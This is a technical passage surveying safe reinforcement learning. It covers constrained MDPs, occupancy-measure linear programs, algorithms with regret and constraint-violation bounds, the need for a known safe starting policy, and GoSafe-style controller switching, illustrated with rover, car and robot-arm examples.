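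In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) therefore plan with the *occupancy measure*, the probability $q_h(s,a)$ that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. Adding these probabilities over all steps gives the expected number of times the agent takes $a$ in $s$. If the rover crosses a gravel patch with probability 0.3 at step 2 and 0.1 at step 5, the expected number of crossings is 0.4. At 2 units of wear per crossing, the patch adds 0.8 units to the expected total.

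Let $P_h(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ at step $h$ after action $a$. For episodes of $H$ steps with a fixed starting state, the best policy solves

$$\max_q \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a)\le d,$$
$$\sum_a q_{h}(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')\,q_{h-1}(s',a'),\qquad q_h(s,a)\ge 0.$$

The equation on the second line means that the probability of being in a state equals the probability of having just arrived there. If we wrote the problem in terms of the policy's action probabilities, it would contain products of many unknowns, because reaching a state at step 5 depends on the actions at steps 1 to 4. In terms of $q$, every expression is a weighted sum. The problem is then a *linear program*, which standard software can solve efficiently. The policy follows from the solution by division:

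$$\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{q_h(s,a)}{\sum_b q_h(s,b)}.$$

Occupancy measures also simplify working with mixtures of policies. If the agent tosses a fair coin before an episode to choose between two policies, its occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' occupancy measures, and its expected cost is the average of their expected costs. The division above then gives a single policy with the same occupancy measure. This policy makes its random choices state by state instead of once at the start.

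### Learning costs and transitions from counts

The agent knows neither the costs nor the transition probabilities, so it estimates both from averages. Let $n_h(s,a)$ be the number of earlier episodes in which it took action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, assume costs between 0 and 1 and use the interval

$$|\hat c_h(s,a)-c_h(s,a)|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(6SAHK/\delta)}{n_h(s,a)}},$$

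where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $K$ the number of episodes. With ten states, two actions, ten steps, 100 million episodes and $\delta=0.01$, the half-width is 0.78 after 100 visits and 0.078 after 10,000.

For the transition probabilities, they use an interval whose width also depends on how random the outcome is. After 10,000 visits in the same example, its half-width is 0.046 for an outcome that occurred 90% of the time and 0.014 for one that occurred every time.

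These intervals need no kernel or Lipschitz constant, because the agent learns about each state and action separately. It can still leave its safe seed because the constraint is on expected total cost. The agent knows that no step can cost more than 1, so a ten-step episode can't cost more than 10, even if it includes unvisited states. The agent can therefore visit those states with a small probability and stay within its budget in expectation. The earlier argument that an agent can't leave its safe seed without assuming something about unvisited states was about a constraint that must hold at every step.

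Unknown transition probabilities complicate the linear program, because the second line then contains products of two unknowns, $P$ and $q$. Efroni and colleagues replace each product with a new variable $z_h(s,a,s')$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and then moving to $s'$. The confidence interval for $P$ becomes a pair of linear constraints on $z$, so the problem is still a linear program, but a much larger one. A grid of 1,600 squares with four actions and 100 steps has 640,000 variables $q$ but about a billion variables $z$. A second version of their algorithm keeps the smaller program by using the estimated probabilities and adding a bonus to account for their error.

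### Optimism about costs

Efroni and colleagues' main algorithm, OptCMDP, uses the most favourable values within the intervals for rewards, transitions and costs. With high probability, the true best policy therefore always satisfies the estimated constraint, so the linear program has a solution. But the resulting policy may exceed the real budget.

Suppose the rover knows the sandy route well but has only narrowed the rocky route's wear to between 3 and 9. The optimistic value, 3, is within the budget, so the rover takes the rocky route every day. Each trip then exceeds the budget by 3. Later, when the lower end of the interval has risen to 7.9, the program's solution takes the rocky route 51% of the time, and the true expected wear is about 5.05, still slightly over the budget.

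The theorem limits the total. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret and the total violation over $K$ episodes are both at most of order

$$\sqrt{S\mathcal{N}H^4K}+(\sqrt{\mathcal{N}}+H)H^2SA,$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many different transitions are possible. Later papers convert it in different ways, so they list different bounds for the same algorithm. Since the main term grows as $\sqrt K$, a run four times as long may have twice the total violation, while the average violation per episode is halved.

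### When violations cancel

There are two ways to add up violations. If $C(\pi_k)$ is the expected cost of the policy used in episode $k$, the two totals are

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\max\left(0,\,C(\pi_k)-d\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{k=1}^K\left(C(\pi_k)-d\right).$$

The first total counts only amounts above the budget. In the second, an episode below the budget offsets an earlier one above it. If the rover takes the rocky route on 50 days and the sandy route on 50 days, with each day's route chosen in advance, the first total is 150 and the second is zero.

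The OptCMDP theorem bounds the first total. Efroni and colleagues also analyse two algorithms that need less computation, OptDual-CMDP and OptPrimalDual-CMDP, but can bound only the second total for them. Both algorithms multiply the cost by a weight, which they raise when the estimated cost exceeds the budget and lower otherwise. For any given weight, the agent only has to find an optimal policy, or improve its current one, for an ordinary MDP whose reward is the original reward minus the weighted cost.

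In the rover example, the two routes are equally good at a price of 1, since $10-8=4-2$. The rocky route is better below that price, and the sandy route is better above it, so the price moves up and down around 1 and the rover switches between routes. Its average wear approaches the budget of 5, but its policy exceeds the budget by 3 on every rocky day. Efroni and colleagues think this weakness comes from the optimisation method rather than from their proof, and they leave open whether a stronger bound is possible.

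Positive and negative regret can also cancel across days. A rover that exceeds the budget by taking the rocky route earns 10, while the best policy within the budget earns 7, so the rover's regret that day is −3, which offsets positive regret on other days. Low total regret is therefore not evidence of a good algorithm unless we also know by how much it exceeded the budget.

Both totals count only expected costs, so they are zero for a rover that tosses a coin every morning, even though it causes 8 units of wear on about half of its trips.

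### Mixing in a known safe policy

To keep every policy within the budget, the agent needs a safe policy to start with, and that policy must cost less than the budget. How a designer can obtain one is a separate problem. Let $C_0$ be its expected cost, and let the *slack* be $\Delta=d-C_0$. The agent also has a candidate policy whose cost it knows only to be at most $U$, where $U>d$. If it uses the candidate with probability $x$ and the safe policy otherwise, its expected cost is at most $(1-x)C_0+xU$. This stays within the budget as long as

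$$x\le\frac{d-C_0}{U-C_0}=\frac{\Delta}{U-C_0}.$$

With a budget of 5, a safe policy with a cost of 2 and a candidate whose cost has an upper bound of 8, the agent can use the candidate with probability $3/6=0.5$. If the safe policy's cost is 4.8 instead, the probability falls to $0.2/3.2=0.0625$. The table shows how the probability rises as the agent learns more about the candidate and the upper bound falls.

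| Upper bound on the candidate's cost | Probability if the safe policy costs 2 | Probability if the safe policy costs 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.375 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 5.3 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 5.05 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The first row applies to a candidate the agent knows nothing about, if episodes have ten steps that cost at most 1 each.

Bounds on regret contain $1/\Delta$ because of the same formula. The agent uses the safe policy with probability $(U-d)/(U-C_0)$, which is at most $(U-d)/\Delta$, and each such episode loses at most $H$ in reward. If the agent chooses its candidate with optimistic cost estimates, the lower end of the candidate's cost interval is within the budget, so $U-d$ is at most the width of the interval. This width shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt k$ after $k$ episodes. Since $1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt K$ is about $2\sqrt K$, the total loss is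 of order $H\sqrt K/\Delta$.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, study an algorithm called S-OPS that really does draw lots between the two policies before each episode. The earlier analysis of S-OPS gave a regret of order $\sqrt K/\Delta^2$ for $\Delta<1$. A small slack slows the agent down twice, because it uses the safe policy more often and therefore also gets less data about the candidate. Zuo and Stradi reduced the bound to $\sqrt K/\Delta$ by analysing both effects together. Whenever the agent mixes exactly as much as the formula allows,

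$$(1-x)\,\Delta=x\,(U-d).$$

The safe policy's share thus depends on $U-d$ multiplied by the probability of running the candidate. A large gap has its full effect only when the agent runs the candidate often, and the agent then also collects the data that narrow the gap.

### OptPess-LP and DOPE

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) finds the mixture with the linear program. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, uses optimistic estimates of rewards and pessimistic estimates of costs. If the agent overestimates a reward, it tries an action that earns less than expected, and the new data correct the estimate. But if it underestimates a cost, the policy it runs may already be over the budget.

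At first the agent has no data about the safe policy, so the upper bound on even that policy's cost exceeds the budget. OptPess-LP therefore runs the safe policy until this bound is below the midpoint between $C_0$ and $d$. Policies close to the safe one then also pass the cost check, so the linear program has many policies to choose from. Estimating a cost to within a fixed fraction of the slack $\Delta$ takes a number of episodes proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, so reducing the slack from 3 to 0.2 makes this phase about 225 times as long.

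Pessimism about costs also discourages exploration, because it gives rarely tried actions high cost estimates, so the reward bonus must be large enough to outweigh it. In the proof, Liu and colleagues compare the chosen policy with a mixture of the safe policy and the true best policy. They set the bonus so that the mixture's estimated reward is at least the best policy's true reward. The mixture's true reward can fall short of the best policy's by an amount proportional to the uncertainty divided by $\Delta$, so the bonus needs the same $1/\Delta$ factor. With ten states and ten steps, OptPess-LP adds 101 times the confidence radius to each cost. It adds about 1,450 times the radius to each reward if the slack is 3, and about 20,300 times if the slack is 0.2.

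DOPE, by Bura and colleagues, adds a second form of optimism by assuming the most favourable transition probabilities within their confidence intervals. This could make a policy's expected total cost look lower than it is, but the pessimistic costs include an allowance for errors in the transition probabilities. Bura and colleagues prove that this allowance covers the largest possible difference between the assumed and true transitions.

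The table gives the main term of each bound, omitting constants, logarithms and terms that don't grow with $K$. The OptDual-CMDP bound is for a single constraint, and its $\rho$ is the reward lost by following some strictly safe policy, divided by that policy's slack.

| Algorithm | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | $\sqrt{S\mathcal{N}H^4K}$ | $\sqrt{S\mathcal{N}H^4K}$, without cancellation |
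| OptDual-CMDP | $\sqrt{(S\mathcal{N}H^2+\rho^2)H^2K}$ | $(1+1/\rho)\sqrt{S\mathcal{N}H^4K}$, with cancellation |
| OptPess-LP | $(H^3/\Delta)\sqrt{S^3AK}$ | 0, with probability at least $1-\delta$ |
| DOPE | $(H^3/\Delta)\,S\sqrt{AK}$ | 0, with probability at least $1-5\delta$ |

DOPE's bound is smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of $\sqrt S$, but both are large. With ten states, two actions, ten steps and a slack of 3, DOPE's bound falls below the trivial limit of $HK$ only after about 220,000 episodes, and OptPess-LP's only after 2.2 million, even if all the omitted constants are 1. With a slack of 0.2, DOPE's figure rises to 50 million episodes.

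The difference between the algorithms can be much greater in practice. Suppose the same small problem has a slack of 3, $\delta=0.01$ and a planned run of 100 million episodes. Suppose also that the safe policy always follows the same path and the cost estimates happen to be exact. By the published formulas, this policy passes OptPess-LP's cost check after about 15 million episodes and DOPE's after about 51,000, mainly because DOPE's transition intervals narrow quickly when outcomes are predictable.

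Bura and colleagues observed this kind of delay in simulations. In one, a wireless station sent video to a device that could store up to 20 packets. At each of ten steps, the station chose either a fast service, which delivered a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which delivered a packet with probability 0.1. It aimed to keep the device from running out of packets while using the fast service at most five times per episode on average. The safe policy was the best policy for a budget of 1. Averaged over 20 runs, OptCMDP exceeded the budget significantly, while DOPE and OptPess-LP stayed within it. DOPE's regret slowed to square-root growth after an initial phase. OptPess-LP had not explored enough by then, and its regret was still growing linearly with the number of episodes.

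In tests of DOPE with several safe policies, those closer to the budget led to somewhat lower regret, the opposite of what the factor $1/\Delta$ would suggest. One likely reason is that a less cautious policy earns more reward while the agent relies on it, which a worst-case bound does not account for.

Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for an agent that knows the expected cost of some safe policy but not the policy itself. It adjusts a penalty weight on cost and aims for a reduced budget $d-\varepsilon_k$, where $\varepsilon_k$ shrinks over time. Its regret has the same main term as OptPess-LP's, and its total violation stays below a constant, however long the run. But this total lets episodes with costs below the full budget offset earlier ones that exceeded it. The constant may also be enormous. In the small example, $\varepsilon_k$ falls to half the slack only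 after almost nine billion episodes, and the proof allows violations until then.

### Linear bandits and linear MDPs

Counting works only if the agent can visit every state and action many times. If expected reward and cost are linear in $m$ known features of each action, the agent can instead use the ellipsoid intervals described earlier.

Research on linear safe bandits uses two constraints. *Linear Stochastic Bandits under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) requires every action to have an expected cost within the limit. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2021) limits the average cost over the agent's random choice of action. With the rover's two routes and a limit of 5, the first constraint rules out the rocky route, but the second allows the rover to take it half the time.

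The bounds also depend on different margins. Zuo and Stradi explain that Amani and colleagues get a better regret bound if the best action is known to be some distance from the limit. That distance may be zero even if the agent knows another action with plenty of slack. The bounds of Pacchiano and colleagues depend instead on the slack of the known safe policy.

In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) also constrain the average cost in their bandit algorithm. Earlier methods built the safe action's features into their cost estimates so that this action always passed the cost check. That is hard to extend to a policy for a whole episode, because the policy may not correspond to any single list of features. Kitamura and colleagues use a simpler rule. If the uncertainty about the safe policy's cost is more than half the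 slack, the agent runs the safe policy. Otherwise, it chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit.

They prove that the first case occurs at most about $m^2/\Delta^2$ times, apart from logarithmic factors. If the noise level and the weights are at most 1, the regret is of order

$$\frac{m^2}{\Delta^2}+\frac{\sqrt{m^3K}}{\Delta}.$$

With high probability, every policy the agent uses meets the constraint.

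Their algorithm for linear MDPs, OPSE-LCMDP, extends this to episodes of $H$ steps. It considers policies that balance reward against cost with a single weight, and it finds a suitable weight by bisection. Its computing time doesn't depend on the number of states. An earlier algorithm for linear MDPs allowed the total violation to grow as $\sqrt K$, and its computing time grew as $K^H$, which is $10^{30}$ for 1,000 episodes of ten steps.

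OPSE-LCMDP keeps every policy's expected total cost within the budget, with a main regret term of $\sqrt{m^5H^8K}/\Delta$. Kitamura and colleagues compare it with an algorithm by Roknilamouki and colleagues, which enforces a limit on every action and has a main term of $\sqrt{m^3H^4K}/\Delta$. With ten features ($m$) and ten steps ($H$), the main term for OPSE-LCMDP is 1,000 times as large. However, a limit on every action can be unnecessarily strict. For example, a drone may briefly use a lot of power as long as its battery lasts until it lands.

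Both algorithms need to know the features in advance. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) covers an agent that has to learn them. Its bounds on regret and violation both grow as $K^{3/4}/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the slack of some policy that the agent need not know. In each round the agent uses $2H+1$ episodes, including auxiliary ones for learning the features, but both bounds exclude the auxiliary episodes. The agent can therefore go through many high-cost episodes during learning even when the total violation in the theorem is low.

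### Several objectives under one budget

A rover may have to balance several objectives, such as collecting samples and saving energy. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends the zero-violation guarantee to this case. Its algorithm, CSTRL, looks for a *Pareto optimal* safe policy, meaning that no other safe policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. For each objective, CSTRL measures how far the policy falls short of the best result any safe policy could achieve. The designer gives each objective a weight, and the algorithm concentrates on the largest weighted shortfalls.

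CSTRL computes a candidate policy with optimistic rewards and costs, then bounds the candidate's cost pessimistically and mixes the candidate with a known safe policy by the formula above. In every round, it also runs one extra episode per objective to learn that objective's best achievable value. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the policies it runs satisfy the constraints. At the end, it averages the occupancy measures of the main policies and derives a single policy from the result. Because expected cost is a weighted sum of visit probabilities, an average of safe occupancy measures is also safe.

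After $T$ rounds, the final policy's shortfall is at most of order

$$H^2S^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac AT}+\frac{H^2}{\Delta^2}\,H^3S^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac AT},$$

plus terms that shrink as $1/T$. With ten steps, the factor $H^2/\Delta^2$ is 11 for a slack of 3 and 2,500 for a slack of 0.2. The square may be avoidable, because CSTRL mixes policies by the same rule as S-OPS, for which Zuo and Stradi replaced $1/\Delta^2$ with $1/\Delta$.

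A variant, PF-CSTRL, explores before anyone has chosen the weights. It directs the agent to actions with uncertain rewards or transitions, again using only safe policies. Afterwards it can compute a policy for any set of weights, so the designer can change priorities without sending the rover out to collect more data.

Li and colleagues also cover "stepwise safety", which limits the expected cost at a particular step. With a limit of 0.1, a collision that costs 1 can still happen at that step with 10% probability.

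Their main theorems assume that the agent knows the safe policy's exact costs. If it knows only the policy, it can first run that policy repeatedly to estimate the costs, and the zero-violation guarantee still holds. If it doesn't know a safe policy either, the guarantee weakens to a constant total violation.

### Whether the dependence on slack is necessary

An agent that is allowed to exceed the budget slightly doesn't need slack. The OptCMDP bound contains no $1/\Delta$. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) gives an algorithm whose regret and violation both grow as $\sqrt K$ when costs come from a fixed distribution, even if no policy has an expected cost below the budget. Its violation bound doesn't let episodes under budget offset episodes over it. The factor $1/\Delta$ in the OptPess-LP and DOPE bounds comes from requiring every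 policy the agent runs to stay within the budget.

Part of this loss is unavoidable. For bandits with a limit on average cost, Kitamura and colleagues cite a lower bound by Pacchiano and colleagues of order $\max(\sqrt{AK},\,1/\Delta^2)$, so any safe algorithm must lose at least order $1/\Delta^2$ in some problem. This term doesn't grow with $K$, but in the bounds for known algorithms $1/\Delta$ also multiplies $\sqrt K$.

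Zuo and Stradi settle the question for rewards that may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, as when a rover's operators keep changing their priorities. They distinguish the slack $\Delta$ of the known safe policy from the largest slack $\Delta^*$ that any policy has. Every safe algorithm must have a regret of at least order

$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\Delta^*}+\frac{1}{\Delta\,\Delta^*}$$

in some problem. Their algorithm MA-OPS matches this apart from logarithmic factors. It first uses the known policy to search safely for one with more slack, and finds one with at least half of $\Delta^*$ after a number of episodes of order $1/(\Delta\Delta^*)$. It then uses the new policy for mixing. If the known policy costs 4.8 and the cheapest possible one costs 2, the factor in front of $\sqrt K$ falls from 5 to about 0.33. A poor safe policy thus slows the agent only at the start, but a budget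 that leaves little room for any policy slows it throughout.

Slack also affects how much data an agent needs to find a good final policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm that needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples if the final policy may exceed the budget by a small amount $\varepsilon$, which is the same order as without a constraint. If the policy must stay within the budget, the algorithm needs about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ samples, where $\zeta$ measures the problem's slack. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves a lower bound showing that this dependence on $\zeta$ is necessary. For tasks that never end, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives an upper bound that also contains the factor $1/\zeta^2$.

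The mixing formula also explains this factor. If the agent knows costs only to within $e$, it must aim for an expected cost about $e$ below the budget. To do so, it must mix a share of roughly $e/\zeta$ of a safer policy into the best policy, which may lose up to $He/\zeta$ in reward. To keep this loss below $\varepsilon$, it must know costs to within $\varepsilon\zeta/H$. Since errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, this takes about $H^2/\zeta^2$ times as many samples as knowing costs to within $\varepsilon$. These results concern the data needed to find the final policy and don't limit the costs the agent incurs while collecting that data.

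For fixed reward distributions and zero violation during learning, a gap remains between the lower bound and what known algorithms achieve. Kitamura and colleagues say it is an open question whether an algorithm could reduce the main term from $\sqrt K/\Delta$ to $\sqrt K$.

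## The assumption of a known safe starting point

Every method above that promises safety from the first trial needs something that the designer already knows to be safe. What that is depends on the setting:

| Setting | What the designer must know | What it must allow besides safety | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can try any certified option next | One safe option | Enough margin to certify a neighbouring option | SafeOpt |
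| The agent has to travel between states | A set of safe states connected by safe paths | A safe move out of the set and a safe way back | SafeMDP, CoLSafe-MDP |
| The dynamics are uncertain | A backup controller and a region it never leaves | Recovery despite errors in the model | SafeMPC, GP shield |
| A budget limits expected total cost | A policy whose expected cost is below the budget | Slack that the agent can use to try other policies | OptPess-LP, DOPE |

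The 2026 methods by Murali and colleagues and Shinde and colleagues still rely on this assumption.

### Room to move and a way back

A safe seed is useless if the algorithm can't certify any other point from it. Suppose a rover starts on a square with a slope of 24°, the limit is 25°, the next square is 1 metre away, and the slope can change by at most 2° per metre. The next square could have a slope of 26°, so the rover can't certify it as safe even with a perfect sensor. If the sensor is accurate to within 1°, the rover can leave only if it measures the starting square's slope as 22° or less.

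In an MDP, safe paths must also connect the seed's states, as Turchetta and colleagues require for SafeMDP. Two flat areas on opposite sides of a crater therefore can't form one seed, because the rover might plan a measurement in an area it can't reach.

A backup controller must keep the system inside its region even if the model is wrong, and a smaller region is not always easier to justify. With the lane-keeping controller from the Lyapunov example, a car at an offset of $s$ metres may be up to $0.6s+0.05$ metres from the centre after one step. A car within 0.2 metres of the centre will be within 0.17 metres after the next step, so it never leaves that strip. A car 0.1 metres from the centre may end up 0.11 metres away, so a strip extending 0.1 metres on each side doesn't qualify.

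### Where a safe seed can come from

Many machines already have a working controller. Its operating record is direct evidence of safety, but the record has to be long. If a controller has completed 300 independent trips without an accident, the 95% upper confidence bound on its accident rate is about 1% per trip. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 accident-free trips. The record also covers only the states that the controller normally encounters, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a learning agent switches to the controller in the middle of an unusual manoeuvre, as it may need to. If human operators prevented some accidents by taking over, the record makes the controller look safer than it is.

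Designers can also use knowledge of the machine. For a method similar to shielding, *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) suggests that the known safe set be either a region around a stable steady state or a set based on expert knowledge. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest designing the initial controller from a rough physical model, since most models are accurate near the target state and less accurate further away. The evidence that the starting point is safe is then a proof about the model and a bound on its error in that region.

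A simulator needs a similar bound. The policy must be safe under every version of the dynamics that the bound allows, not only the simulated one. For example, the car in the earlier braking example needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the real brakes may be 20% weaker, the policy has to allow 50 metres. On an icy road where the car slows by only 2 metres per second every second, it needs 100 metres, and an error bound measured on dry roads no longer applies.

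A policy trained to imitate a person's safe demonstrations isn't necessarily safe. Its small errors can take it into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. If it makes such an error in 1% of steps, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 63%. The person may also have reacted to something the sensors didn't record, such as engine noise. Supervised trials of the policy are therefore much better evidence of its safety than the demonstrator's safety record.

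### Certifying a policy from past episodes

Logged data can show that a policy's expected cost is within the budget. Suppose a rover's wear on any trip is between 0 and 10, and the budget allows an average of 5. As in the earlier example, the sandy route causes 2 units of wear and the rocky route 8. The candidate policy takes the rocky route on 40% of trips, so its expected wear is 4.4, but the designer doesn't know this.

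If the logs contain $n$ independent trips with this policy and their average wear is $\bar c$, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the expected wear that is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$U=\bar c+10\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The designer can use the policy as a seed if $U$ is below 5.

Often the logs come from a different policy. If the old policy took the rocky route on only 20% of trips, the designer can weight the wear on each rocky trip by $0.4/0.2=2$ and on each sandy trip by $0.6/0.8=0.75$. The average weighted wear is again an unbiased estimate for the candidate. But a single weighted trip can now count for up to 20 units of wear, which doubles the margin of error. The table gives $U$ for $\delta=0.05$, assuming an estimated average of exactly 4.4 in each case.

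| Number of past trips | Bound from the candidate's own trips | Bound from the old policy's trips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.62 | 6.85 |
| 500 | 4.95 | 5.49 |
| 1,000 | 4.79 | 5.17 |
| 2,000 | 4.67 | 4.95 |

With 100 trips, the designer has to reject a safe policy for lack of evidence. With 1,000 of the candidate's own trips, the policy passes, but the designer can count on a slack of only 0.21, when the true slack is 0.6. Under the mixing formula from the previous section, an agent could then try a new policy with a cost of up to 8 on only 7% of trips, instead of the 17% that the true slack would allow.

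The weights become a serious problem when a policy makes many choices per episode, because they multiply. If it makes ten choices and each has a weight of up to 2, the episode's weight can reach 1,024. If the old policy never took some action that the candidate takes, the logs contain no evidence about that action.

The bound also assumes that the designer chose the candidate and the number of trips before looking at the data. A designer who tests 20 candidates on the same logs must divide $\delta$ by 20, which raises the bound for 500 of the candidate's own trips from 4.95 to 5.17. The most important assumption is that future trips resemble past ones. If winter weather raises the wear on the rocky route from 8 to 10, the candidate's expected wear rises to 5.2, which exceeds the budget even though the candidate passed the test.

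### Reaching separate safe regions

The seed also limits what the agent can eventually find, because SafeOpt can't cross an unsafe gap between safe regions. *BOATS* (2024), a paper on controlling thermoacoustic systems, demonstrates a case where SafeOpt misses the best setting for this reason.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) gets around this limit because a robot with bad controller parameters doesn't have an accident immediately. It first has to move into a dangerous state, and another controller can take over before it does.

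GoSafe begins by running SafeOpt on the controller parameters, always starting the robot from the same state. When this yields nothing new, it tries certified combinations of parameters and other starting states to learn the states from which each controller can keep the robot safe. It then tries uncertified parameters and monitors the robot's state throughout the trial. If the robot reaches the edge of the region where a known controller can recover, GoSafe switches to that controller. If the trial ends without a switch, GoSafe adds the new parameters to the safe set and explores around them with SafeOpt.

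The parameters used in an interrupted trial may still be safe. GoSafe therefore keeps a list of interrupted trials and can repeat one later if it has since learned to recover from the state where it interrupted that trial.

GoSafe needs a grid over all possible states to learn where its controllers work. According to *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023), this is already difficult with more than three state variables. GoSafeOpt avoids the grid by storing every state it measures during a safe run, together with the controller that was running. Starting that controller from any of these states would also have been safe, because the rest of the run would have been the same.

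When it tries uncertified parameters, it compares the current state $s$ with the stored pairs. The trial may continue if some stored state $s'$ and controller $\pi'$ satisfy

$$l(\pi')\ \ge\ L\left(d(s,s')+\Xi\right),$$

where $l(\pi')$ is the lower bound on the controller's safety margin, $L$ bounds how fast this margin changes with the starting state, and $\Xi$ is the furthest the robot can move between two measurements. For example, let $l(\pi')=0.3$, $L=2$ and $\Xi=0.02$. At a distance of 0.12 from the stored state, the right-hand side is 0.28, so the trial continues. By the next measurement, the distance may be 0.14. The right-hand side is then 0.32, and GoSafeOpt switches to the stored controller, which still has a margin of at least $0.3-2\times0.14=0.02$. If the robot can actually move by 0.05 between measurements, it may already be 0.17 away, where the stored controller no longer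 has a guaranteed margin.

### What the switch requires

GoSafe and GoSafeOpt still need a safe seed and the usual assumptions about smoothness and noise. They also assume that the robot's motion is deterministic and changes continuously, and that its full state can be monitored. GoSafeOpt also needs a correct value for $\Xi$, which Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge can be hard to estimate. GoSafe's seed needs an extra margin to cover the gaps in the method's grid of states.

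Switching works only if safety depends on the worst moment of a run, such as the smallest distance to a wall. It doesn't enforce a limit on a total that adds up over the run, because a robot that has used 3 of its 5 allowed units may need another 3 to recover.

If these assumptions hold, every trial in the run is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. GoSafe and GoSafeOpt can find the best controller only if its path also stays within the states from which they have a known way to recover. Otherwise, they interrupt it every time. Both algorithms can thus move between separate sets of safe controller parameters, but they can't take the system through unsafe states, such as a canyon in a rover's path.

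### Experiments on a pendulum and a robot arm

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm. The motor must keep the pole upright by turning only the arm. GoSafe tuned two controller parameters without the pole ever falling. After 20 trials of SafeOpt and 100 trials from other starting states, it began trying uncertified parameters. It interrupted most of these trials, but eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller.

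EIC, a method that discourages unsafe trials without ruling them out, found similar controllers in two runs after 28 and 18 trials. The pendulum failed 10 times in one run and 7 in the other. GoSafe avoided these failures but needed many more trials.

The result doesn't test the theorem, because Baumann and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 3 instead of computing it. The half-width of their confidence interval is $\sqrt\beta\,\sigma$, which taken literally is only 1.7 standard deviations. But they switched controllers whenever the certified margin fell below 1 radian, out of a possible 1.57, which made the experiment much more cautious.

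Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. In a simulated reaching task with six state variables and two parameters, they ran it 20 times for 200 trials each. SafeOpt hardly improved on the initial controller. GoSafeOpt reached a separate safe region and came within 0.007 of the best value found by a grid search. On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, so about four of the 4,000 were unsafe, while all of SafeOpt's were safe. The unsafe trials occurred during ordinary SafeOpt-style exploration, not while GoSafeOpt was trying uncertified parameters.

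In a second simulated task, where the arm had to follow a path, GoSafeOpt tuned four parameters without an unsafe trial. EIC reached similar performance but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per run.

On the real arm, GoSafeOpt tuned the controller's stiffness in three directions while the arm followed a path near a wall. The initial controller had 60% of the manufacturer's reference stiffness. In three runs of 50 trials each, the arm never violated the constraint, and GoSafeOpt found better controllers than a version of SafeOpt designed for larger problems. In two directions it chose 120% of the reference stiffness, the highest value allowed, so the best setting may lie outside the allowed range. Sukhija and colleagues couldn't show that this task had separate safe regions. If the 150 trials were independent, a true failure rate of 2% would produce no failures about one time in 20.

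### How much does the assumption give away?

Critics object that a safe seed can contain much of what the agent is supposed to learn. Berkenkamp and colleagues raise this objection to earlier methods that used backup policies for the whole state space, and say it is unclear how anyone would find such policies. Their own method needs an initial controller only for a small region. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, also assume only a local backup controller, but concede that for general systems such a controller and its region are "difficult to find". The hopping robot in Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments is a good example of the problem, because the result came entirely from the backup policy.

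Defenders of the assumption say that a cautious policy is often available and leaves plenty to learn. Baumann and colleagues say that robot designers can often get safe initial parameters from a simulator or from their knowledge of the machine. Sukhija and colleagues say that a mobile robot can start with a policy that barely moves it. Koller and colleagues suggest starting a car with a simple controller that keeps it near the centre of the lane at low speed. Wendl and colleagues found with their race car that a safe policy from a simulator can leave much room for improvement.

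The defenders' argument is strongest for machines that are already in use and can safely stop. A parked rover, for example, is usually safe, so choosing its seed requires little knowledge. The critics' argument is stronger when stopping is unsafe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a patient may be harmed by receiving no treatment. For a pole-balancing robot, keeping the pole upright is most of the task, so a designer who can already guarantee it has solved the hardest part.

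Even then, the designer needs more than a working controller. Sukhija and colleagues started from a version of the manufacturer's controller, but they also used a simulator to find suitable ranges for the kernel parameters and $\beta$, and then adjusted the kernel and other settings in controlled experiments on the arm. They describe the method's assumptions as "hard to verify" in practice.

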